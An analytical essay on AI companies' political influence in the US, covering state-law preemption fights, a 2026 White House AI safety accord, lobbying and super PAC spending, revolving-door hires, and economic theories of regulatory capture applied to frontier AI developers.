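In March 2025, OpenAI proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government on safety and security and receive relief from state AI laws in return. Economists usually have to infer that a company is offering voluntary restraint to avoid regulation, but OpenAI put the exchange in writing. It presented the proposal as a way to keep the United States ahead of China and argued that hundreds of different state bills would slow American companies down.

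In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. It contained no federal safety standard to replace them. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pressed the Senate to approve the ban, although Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, publicly criticized it. Despite this lobbying, the Senate removed the ban on July 1 by 99 votes to 1, because governors and legislators of both parties wanted to keep their powers.

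Supporters of preempting state AI laws kept up their campaign, but failed to attach preemption to a defense bill late in 2025. That December, Trump issued an executive order in which he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. A president cannot override state laws by order alone, so in 2026 the White House sent Congress a proposed national framework. Congress has not enacted the framework, which would create no new regulator.

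The developers disagree about what should replace state laws:

- **OpenAI** has asked for federal rules instead of state ones. It has nevertheless accepted some state laws after they passed, and *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary on the industry, reports that in September 2026 it reversed its opposition to California safety bills.
- **Anthropic** opposed the ten-year ban, which Amodei called too blunt. He suggested that Congress require developers to disclose their safety practices, and that this federal standard could then replace state laws.
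- **Google** asked in 2025 for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models.
- **Meta** has complained about a patchwork of state rules and backed the ten-year ban.
- **Microsoft and Amazon** supported the ban through their lobbyists.
- **Nvidia's** chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned in December 2025 that regulation state by state would bring the industry to a halt.
- **xAI** has fought state regulation in court, suing over a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data.

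So even Anthropic would accept preemption under some conditions. The effect would depend mainly on how strict the federal law was. One that copied SB 53 would change little for developers in California but would cancel the audits in Illinois. A ban on state AI laws without a federal standard would have removed all of these duties.

Supporters of preemption often appeal to the race with China. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes safer by giving up oversight to win. He accepts that AI raises national security problems but argues that they call for stronger regulation. Each country that drops its safeguards gives its rival a reason to do the same. His argument is more convincing against the 2025 ban than against a uniform federal law, since a country could have one set of strict rules and still move quickly.

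### The White House accord of September 2026

The Trump administration took office promising to free AI from government control. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the administration was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, after Anthropic's Mythos proved very good at finding security flaws. In June Trump ordered a voluntary system for government review of models before release. In September the White House seemed to change direction again, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

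The White House Accord on Super Intelligence apparently began at a state dinner for the Chinese president, where Mark Zuckerberg of Meta sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson and they discussed concerns about AI regulation. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to that evening, citing a source familiar with the events. Zuckerberg then spoke to Huang about principles that the large companies could all accept, and circulated a draft before they met Trump, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Zuckerberg thus wrote the first draft of the American accord after Meta had been the only large developer to refuse to sign any part of the European code.

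Trump signed the accord on September 29 with Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, and executives from the chipmaker AMD and the data company Palantir attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The text fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of it. Every company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

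1. **Internal controls** that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team** that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** that makes its own assessment of the controls.
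4. **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors and oversees the response.

The companies said they were committed to these steps "regardless of whether this is required of companies", though they accepted that governments might later write the steps into law.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". As The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains, the accord imposes no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance and does not specify what an auditor must test. It also leaves out the strongest promise from Seoul, to withhold a model if the company cannot keep its risks below a threshold. Under the four layers, the auditor reports to the company's board, and the company does not have to show the findings to the public or the government. A developer could therefore receive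 a damning audit, release the model anyway and still claim to have followed the accord.

*Incumbent Advantage* argues that every signatory already had all four layers, and that the accord fell short of what the companies had publicly demanded that month. Amodei, for example, had called for a slowdown and for outside evaluators working inside the companies. The Associated Press was more cautious on the first point, reporting that companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, defended the accord as a balance between regulation and room for innovation, including innovation in safety. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society thought only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the risks.

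The accord became more specific in December. After meeting with Trump's new AI task force, the signatories agreed to form their internal teams, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they are to have minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The deadlines make it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor has found anything or the company has acted on it. Emil Michael, Anthropic's opponent in the Pentagon dispute, is one of the task force's vice chairs.

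If Congress writes the accord into law, the signatories will have helped draft rules they already follow, while smaller developers will have to pay for new auditors and committees. *Incumbent Advantage* describes this as the accord's real value to the companies. This objection would be weaker if lawmakers applied the rules only to companies with revenue above a high threshold, as California did.

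The accord fits the conditions for forestalling better than any of the state laws do. Most of the industry joined, the promises were modest, and a campaign for regulation was under way. Lawmakers faced pressure to curb AI five weeks before the congressional elections. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent $7.5 million on lobbying in Washington that quarter, according to Infobae's report on their filings. The reported conversation between Zuckerberg and Johnson is better evidence of a motive than the timing, because it connects the draft to worries about regulation. But the account comes largely from an anonymous source and does not show whether Zuckerberg wanted to prevent a law, shape one or reassure the public.

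Timing alone can be misleading. The accord fell on the anniversary of both Newsom's veto of SB 1047 (September 29, 2024) and his signing of SB 53 (September 29, 2025), but nobody supposes the dates are connected.

The accord has also shown little sign so far of reducing demand for a law. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Transformer counted three major proposals to regulate frontier AI that were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Zuckerberg had told reporters that the accord was a start and not the only thing the industry would ever do.

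## Lobbying, election money and the exchange of staff

### What companies report spending in Washington

Meta, whose chief executive drafted the September accord, spent about $5.9 million on federal lobbying that quarter, more than any other large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a company record.

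The AI developers at first spent little on lobbying. OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023, according to *AI Lobby Expands*. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than twice as much in the second quarter of 2026 as it had a year earlier. Older companies still spend more. Google spent $3.57 million and Microsoft $2.69 million in the same quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Google's parent company, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI early in 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

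These sums cover all of a company's lobbying. Meta's lobbyists also work on children's safety, privacy and energy. Companies list the issues they lobby on but not the amount spent on each, so nobody can say how much of Meta's $5.9 million concerned AI. Dan Auble, a researcher at the campaign finance group OpenSecrets, says there is no way to calculate an accurate amount for any single issue (Auble, in *Income vs Expenses*).

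The number of organizations that lobby on AI rose from about 460 in 2023 to 774 in 2025, according to the OpenSecrets figures in *AI Lobby Expands* and Truthout. Many of them are not on the developers' side. The American recording industry's trade association, which has fought AI companies over copyright, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, Bloomberg Government found. Groups concerned with AI risk or civil rights typically spend only a few hundred thousand dollars a year.

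The reports also omit some influence. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* explains that a person does not count as a lobbyist if she spends less than 20% of her working time for a client on lobbying over three months. Zuckerberg's dinner conversation with the House speaker would not by itself have required him to register.

### Why the totals disagree

POGO puts third-quarter lobbying spending by Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.5 million, but the companies' reports add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia using the tax code's definition of lobbying while the other two use the definition in the lobbying law.

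Companies that choose the tax definition of lobbying must include state lobbying and appeals to the public, which the lobbying law leaves out, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025). Nvidia's figure may therefore include state lobbying, so comparing it with Anthropic's is risky. *All politics is local, but lobbying is federal and local* (2014) warns that the choice of definition has misled scholars who use the data. But that choice cannot explain why POGO's sum for the same three companies is $1.7 million higher.

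Double counting is a more likely explanation. A company with its own lobbyists must include its payments to outside firms in the total it reports, and those firms report the same money again. Auble warns against adding the two. If POGO added them, its dollar totals are too high, including its estimate that the three companies have spent $37 million since the start of 2024. Either way, spending grew between the second and third quarters of 2026, by 23% according to POGO and by about 31% based on the companies' own reports.

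### Who paid for the election campaigns

Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, the Public First network's nonprofit, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. That is about seven times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year. OpenAI itself is not among the named donors to the rival network, Leading the Future.

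| Whose money | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's | Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million |
| A company's | Meta | Its own super PACs for state elections | $65 million planned |
| An executive's | Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| An executive's | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Public First | $1 million |
| Investors' | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $50 million |

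Critics often combine corporate and personal political donations. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from developers, executives and investors. That total gives a sense of the industry's wealth, but not of what any one company chose to do. The difference would have mattered to Friedman, who objected to executives spending the owners' money on causes but not to their spending their own. But an executive's fortune may depend on his company's success, so a personal gift can serve the same interest as a corporate one. OpenAI's employees seem to have seen Brockman's donations this way. According to NDTV Profit, they protested so strongly after Leading the Future helped to defeat Alex Bores that Brockman canceled a second gift of $25 million.

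The Brockmans also gave $25 million to a committee supporting Trump, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, far more than the two AI networks combined. Much of that went to Republicans in Texas, so the total is a poor measure of what xAI wanted on AI policy.

Anthropic said in February that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation had "vast resources" (WYSU, 2026). Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said his group wanted a "smart national regulatory framework" that would create American jobs and help the country stay ahead of China. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) also quotes him as promising to protect consumers without giving in to "extreme ideological gatekeepers".

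According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic donated to Public First Action on the condition that the group not spend the money on elections. This keeps Anthropic's money out of campaign advertisements, but Anthropic may still influence them. If Anthropic pays for a group's research and staff, the group can spend more of its other donations on candidates.

Both networks also include a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Campaigners call election spending from such undisclosed sources "dark money". *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for federal preemption in late 2025. Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars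 into 2026 election*. Anthropic disclosed its gifts voluntarily. In an article that the Office of Rep. Lieu republished, Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who co-founded Public First, said that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had also given money, but outsiders cannot verify this.

Fundraising totals need the same care as lobbying totals. Leading the Future said it raised $125 million in 2025, but its main committee reported $50.3 million, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). A network's own total can include money raised by affiliated groups and pledges that donors have not yet paid and can still withdraw, as Brockman did.

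### The Alex Bores primary

Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target in November 2025. According to Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, he was one of many Democrats running for an open House seat in Manhattan and was far from leading. The group called his RAISE Act an example of the "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic" rules that would help China. The attack made him better known, and Weigel thought it had helped his campaign.

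The advertisements against him were often about subjects other than AI. Some attacked his former job at Palantir, which works for the US immigration authorities, as Common Dreams' *'What Oligarchy Looks Like'* describes. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was himself a donor to Leading the Future. The group followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC whose 2024 advertisements were about whatever moved voters and rarely about cryptocurrency. Many Manhattan Democrats who saw the Palantir advertisements would not have known that investors in AI companies had paid for them, or why.

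Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). In June he finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Public First lost despite spending nearly twice as much, but Leading the Future gained little on policy because Lasher, the new member of Congress, also wants AI companies to be more careful.

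A single race cannot show whether the attacks beat Bores, because nobody can observe the same primary without the money. He blamed AI "oligarchs" for his defeat. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, thought Leading the Future did not celebrate because it knew it was not responsible (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). Candidates who start behind usually lose, even without $8 million in attacks against them. But Bores might have won with Public First's help if nobody had attacked him.

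The victory also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. Brockman canceled his second gift, and the investor Ron Conway, another large donor, said he would not give again. The network's main super PAC reported no new donations in the third quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

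### Win rates and safe seats

After the November elections, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress (85%) had won, with two races still uncalled, compared with 10 of the 17 backed by its rival, Public First (59%). But Leading the Future backed many candidates who were almost certain to win, and most of them would have won without its help, so its higher win rate doesn't show that its support was more effective.

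Sledge found that the AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races by late October. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and then largely withdrew. Campaign finance experts told him that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become.

Leading the Future gave a different reason for preferring primaries, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. It thought money did more there to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. This is plausible, because few people vote in primaries and those who do cannot choose by party. In Illinois, the network spent more than $1.1 million to help Melissa Bean win a Democratic primary. Cryptocurrency and pro-Israel groups also supported her, so it is hard to credit her win to any one group.

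Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that most of Leading the Future's candidates in contested general elections lost. The network spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on her, and she lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

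These defeats are also weak evidence about the effect of the money, because Democrats did well almost everywhere. Most Republicans supported by either AI network lost, and Public First's best-known winners, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, were Democrats. A primary such as Valerie Foushee's in North Carolina is more informative, because she won it narrowly with more than $1.6 million from a Public First group. But the margin does not show how she would have done without the money.

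According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), two groups critical of AI companies, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, campaigned against 11 candidates, all of whom lost. Some were Republicans who might have lost anyway. Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The industry's losses on these measures suggest that money does not decide elections.

### Can a threat work when the candidate loses?

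A network like Leading the Future may care less about winning elections than about frightening legislators. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, thinks the network wanted to "intimidate" legislators into avoiding AI regulation altogether.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a legislator would gain 2 points of support by sponsoring an AI bill and lose 10 if an attack campaign followed. If she thinks the chance of an attack is 1 in 10, her expected loss is 1 point, and she sponsors the bill. If she thinks the chance is 4 in 10, her expected loss is 4 points, and she doesn't. A super PAC could raise every other legislator's estimate of the risk by attacking one sponsor very publicly. It could then deter them without spending more, and no filing would show which bills they had decided not to introduce.

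The 2026 elections probably weakened such threats. Two-thirds of voters said in the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, so a legislator may gain more by supporting regulation than before. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's money on this issue. Members also know that Public First may defend them. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked the AI super PACs in his campaign and won a seat in the state senate.

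Leading the Future's support does not guarantee a candidate's loyalty either. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" and said that AI could "destroy our kids". Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 in support, stressed the need to preserve American innovation in federal legislation. His view is close to the network's, but he may have held it before the network helped him.

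However, Leading the Future can succeed without a friendly majority. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Hunt pointed out after the election, so 41 senators can stop one. Modest access may therefore be enough to weaken a bill, though never enough to pass one. The network ended the campaign with just over $20 million and says it will spend again in 2028. A senator who expects a difficult race that year may take the threat of that spending more seriously than the election results seem to justify.

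### Two networks and one industry

AI super PACs that favor stricter rules have outspent those that favor light regulation. Reports to the Federal Election Commission, which Gage cites, show $44.4 million in spending on races by groups that favor stricter rules and $27.9 million by their opponents. The two main networks' own totals are higher, at more than $63 million for Public First, which favors stricter rules, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future, which favors light regulation. These totals may include activities that do not count as spending for or against a candidate. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability", but this is wrong about the super PACs.

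AI companies and their investors therefore do not all want the same thing from elections. Investors in many AI startups may prefer the lightest possible rules, while a developer that already pays for safety work can more easily accept strict ones. A politician who angers one network may gain the other's support, which gives her more freedom than she would have if the industry were united.

Both networks accept some rules, including protections for children online, and neither wants to stop the development of AI. They disagree mainly about whether and when a federal law should override state laws. No network of comparable wealth represents voters who want to halt data center construction or keep large companies out of politics. Colin McGlynn, an adviser to the progressive group Demand Progress Action, would prefer that none of these super PACs existed, but since they do, he is glad that some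 of the money supports regulation.

Anthropic's support for stricter rules is still political influence by a company that the rules would bind. Wiener and Rutinel, who wrote two of the country's most sweeping state AI laws, will enter the House with help from a network that Anthropic funds. They may write federal rules for Anthropic and its rivals. The company's money could make good legislation more likely, but could also make these legislators reluctant to propose something that Anthropic opposes. As with Alder, its support for regulation in general does not show which specific standard it would fight for. Observers could learn more if Public First backed a candidate who wanted a rule that Anthropic had publicly rejected.

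### From government to the companies and back

Outsiders can identify many of the former officials companies recruit, because federal lobbyists must list any senior government or congressional posts they held in the previous 20 years. Mary Croghan, an in-house lobbyist at Anthropic, had been a senior Republican aide on the judiciary committee and worked in the White House. A colleague had worked for a Democratic congressman and on Kamala Harris's 2016 Senate campaign. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports that Anthropic has also hired outside firms close to each party. People whom Republicans trust are useful to a company in a dispute with a Republican administration.

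OpenAI's outside lobbyists have included Norm Coleman, a former Republican senator from Minnesota. Former senators may not lobby Congress for two years after they leave office. Coleman left in 2009, so the restriction expired years before OpenAI was founded, but he still had his contacts and his knowledge of the Senate.

Elizabeth Kelly's move was more directly connected to the regulation of frontier models. She was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which arranged in August 2024 to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. She left in early 2025 and then joined Anthropic, where she worked on socially beneficial uses of AI. Federal officials must withdraw from matters that affect a company once they start discussing a job with it, and senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving. Neither rule forbids them to take the job. The rules also do little about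 officials who hope for an offer but have not begun to discuss one, even though they already have a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

People who move from AI companies into government can bring knowledge that it badly needs. Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions, became the same institute's head of AI safety in 2024. Without people like him, the institute would have depended even more on what developers told it. He also brought relationships with people at the companies whose models he would assess. A ban on such hires would remove the risk that these relationships influence assessments, but it would also deprive the institute of much of this expertise.

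Investors can take government posts without giving up their investments. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's chief adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 and remained a partner in his firm. It is a federal crime for officials to take part in matters that affect their own finances unless they first obtain a waiver. The White House granted Sacks waivers for both subjects after he agreed to sell many of his holdings. In November 2025, The New York Times reported that he still had hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest and said he had followed the rules. Weigel reports that Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies called Trump's main AI adviser "a representative of Big Tech".

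The two sides were partly arguing about different questions. A waiver can make an official's participation legal, but he still has the financial interest and therefore has a conflict in Thompson's sense.

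## Regulatory capture and the evidence for it in AI

Sacks's investments gave him a conflict of interest, but they do not show that AI companies have captured regulation. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues count a policy outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it. By this definition, it is not capture when a company persuades a legislature to pass a good law, or when a legislature passes a bad law without industry influence.

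Theories of capture differ on how companies gain influence and what they do with it. Some predict strict rules that protect large companies from competition, and others predict rules too weak to protect the public.

### Rules that keep rivals out

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Governments can compel people to do things, which companies cannot. An industry could use that power to obtain cash subsidies, but these would attract new companies seeking a share, so it often does better to ask for limits on who may compete. For example, by 1971 the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a new major airline since its creation in 1938.

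Voters put up with this because a large public is harder to organize than a few companies, as Maxwell and colleagues also assumed. ProMarket (2021) traces the idea to the economist Mancur Olson.

Stigler tested his theory on state weight limits for trucks, which every state had by the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-distance freight to trucks. If interest groups explained the limits, states should have allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where rail journeys were so long that trucks posed little threat to railroads. Stigler also expected higher limits where roads were good. All three predictions held for four-wheeled trucks, and together these factors explained about half the variation between states. But a legislature that cared only about the public would also have allowed heavier trucks on better roads, so part of the pattern fits both explanations.

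Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made the idea famous. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman takes a milder position, accepting that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still hurt small competitors. Large companies handle the expense of drug approval much better than small ones, and many small banks closed after the United States tightened financial regulation in 2010.

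For AI, Stigler's theory predicts that the largest developers will ask for licenses, or for expensive requirements that they already meet.

Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in 1983 how such a request can become popular. Baptists supported laws against selling liquor on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close that day. The two groups never had to meet, and the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to do what the bootleggers wanted.

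The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, casts AI safety campaigners as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers, though it accepts that many campaigners are sincere. It expects developers to support safety laws whose costs fall mainly on smaller rivals, but does not identify an AI law that has had this effect. It would prefer private standards and insurance to public regulation. It also reports that quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80% since 2023 and that five or six companies have taken turns in the lead. This competition gives the leading companies a motive to seek protection from rivals, but also suggests that they have not obtained it.

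Yandle's theory also leaves open whether the law is good. If a safety rule prevents attacks, it may be worth having even if a developer profits from it. Similar alliances can form against regulation. In the 2025 campaign to stop states from enforcing AI laws, people sincerely worried about China wanted the same thing as companies worried about compliance costs.

### What compliance costs a small developer

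The claim that regulation protects large companies usually rests on fixed costs. Suppose that a law requires every developer to spend $5 million a year on staff, tests and an auditor, whatever its size. The burden is that cost divided by revenue:

| Annual revenue | Burden if the law covers everyone | Burden if it exempts companies below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | 0 |
| $400 million | 1.25% | 0 |
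| $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The cost of complying with the law could ruin the smallest company while barely affecting the largest, but an exemption removes that cost for the smallest companies. California and New York both set a $500 million threshold for their main duties, so those duties seem unlikely to keep a startup out of the market. A company just below the threshold does have a small incentive to stay there.

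The exemption fits Stigler's observation that small companies have more influence in politics than in the market, and often get better terms. When the US government rationed imported oil in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest received 3.8%.

Actual compliance costs for frontier developers are uncertain. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) cites an estimate that companies in the European Union spend up to $35,000 a year complying with the AI Act, not counting certification and some other requirements. That could matter to a company with five employees. But even the hypothetical $5 million is only 0.5% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run. An economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said the argument about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" at that scale.

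A license is different because the regulator can refuse or delay it. A startup with enough money for a year may not survive a nine-month wait, whereas Google would. Some rules also apply regardless of revenue. The EU presumes that a model needs its strictest rules if training it took more than a certain amount of computing power, even if the developer earns very little.

### Capture as an accusation

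In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models, but that the rules should not stop small companies and open-source projects from innovating. Critics suspected him of seeking the kind of protection Stigler described. That October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. LeCun's accusation, like Altman's proposal, suited his employer, because Meta released its models for anyone to download, which a licensing system might have made difficult. A few days later, Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* argued that not every safety rule amounts to capture and noted that even challengers to the largest companies were asking the government to intervene.

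OpenAI's later conduct doesn't fit the accusation well. If it had wanted licensing in order to shut out rivals, it should have wanted it more as they caught up. Instead, it opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and the next year offered the federal government voluntary cooperation in return for relief from state laws. Altman may still have been insincere in 2023. If he expected Congress to do nothing, he could propose licensing with little risk that OpenAI would need a license.

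The best-known accusation against Anthropic came from Sacks in October 2025. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had published an essay about his fears of advanced AI. Sacks responded that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

Amodei replied a week later that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed out that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and said Anthropic would prefer a federal standard.

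The exemption is a good answer to the charge that SB 53 shuts out startups, but a weaker one to the charge that Anthropic encourages state regulation in general. Another state could copy the law without the threshold, and startups that pay to use Claude may bear some of Anthropic's compliance costs. But in his post, Sacks identified no rule that Anthropic had obtained at the public's expense, so he described a motive rather than capture. His investments are a reason to check his claim carefully, but they do not make it false.

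Companies can use accusations of capture as a lobbying tool. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies that accuse others of capture when it serves their own interests. They cite research on Boston, where talk of captured regulators helped legitimize deregulating taxis and ride-hailing. Someone who believes that regulation always ends up serving the largest companies will probably want less of it. Another essay in ProMarket argues that capture alone rarely justifies dismantling a whole system of regulation. If AI companies defeated a useful safety law by calling it capture, that would be capture under Wei and colleagues' definition.

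### Rules that are too weak

In a 1991 model by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, a regulator knows more than the legislature it reports to. The regulator may discover something that a company wants to keep from the legislature, and the company can offer favors in return for silence.

Suppose a regulator learns that a model needs $80 million worth of extra safeguards. The developer would pay up to $80 million to keep this quiet. It cannot legally hand over cash, so it offers indirect favors, such as the prospect of a good job, and each dollar it spends is worth only 25 cents to the regulator. The legislature can count on an honest report only if

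reward for honesty ≥ 0.25 × $80 million = $20 million.

No legislature would pay an official that much. Laffont and Tirole show that a legislature may do better to write the rules so that less money depends on the regulator's report. Applied to frontier developers, their theory predicts that capture is most likely where few people can see the test results, and that the risk grows as models become more valuable. In practice, a developer may not need the regulator to stay silent, because it can often withhold the information from the regulator too.

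James Kwak, a legal scholar, described a kind of capture in which the company offers no favors. He argued that financial regulators before the 2008 crisis leaned toward the views of people who seemed to belong to their own group, had higher status or moved in the same social circles. A regulator influenced this way may sincerely believe what she says. In AI, Kwak's theory predicts that officials will defer to developers even on questions that technical knowledge doesn't settle, such as how much risk the public should accept. This is hard to test, because an official who defers to a developer's prestige behaves much like one who has good reason to trust its engineers.

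The political scientist Daniel Carpenter uses the term "corrosive capture" for cases where an industry weakens regulation instead of using it against rivals. On this theory, frontier developers will lobby for fewer duties, smaller fines and less enforcement. Their lobbying so far fits this prediction better than Stigler's. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and several large developers supported the ten-year ban on state enforcement.

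AI has features that should make most of these mechanisms more effective. In 2025 the philosopher Thomas Metcalf named three such features: rapid innovation, industry's superior information, and the concentration of resources in a few companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) uses his argument to warn that legislators who hurry to protect the public may expose it to capture instead. Metcalf's argument gives a reason to expect capture, but it doesn't depend on evidence from actual AI laws. Rapid innovation may also make capture less valuable, since a rule that favors this year's leading company could favor a different one next year.

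### Seventeen interviews

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts who had watched AI companies at work, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. Most were in the United States. The researchers did not contact anyone then employed by a company that develops general-purpose AI models. They showed each interviewee a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

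| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss) | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Academic capture | 10 |
| Information management (withholding facts or choosing which to release) | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

These figures measure how many interviewees thought a channel was important, not how much it changed any policy. Some are also out of date. Only four interviewees mentioned donations and gifts, but the interviews took place two years before AI super PACs spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional races.

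The interviewees' concern about agenda-setting has held up better. Some worried that companies were setting the terms for regulation through voluntary policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House pledge, and the laws of 2025 largely followed the companies' frameworks. Wei and colleagues add that such influence is not always harmful, since self-regulation can be useful.

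Most interviewees who worried about capture expected it to produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted that it was happening or could work. A former congressional staffer combined the two concerns and suggested that a large company may want the law to require only what it already does, as in Alder's case.

Most interviewees did not think that the industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. This is limited reassurance, because the United States then had almost no regulation of general-purpose AI to capture. The sample was also small, and Wei and colleagues selected people for their expertise, partly through referrals, rather than at random.

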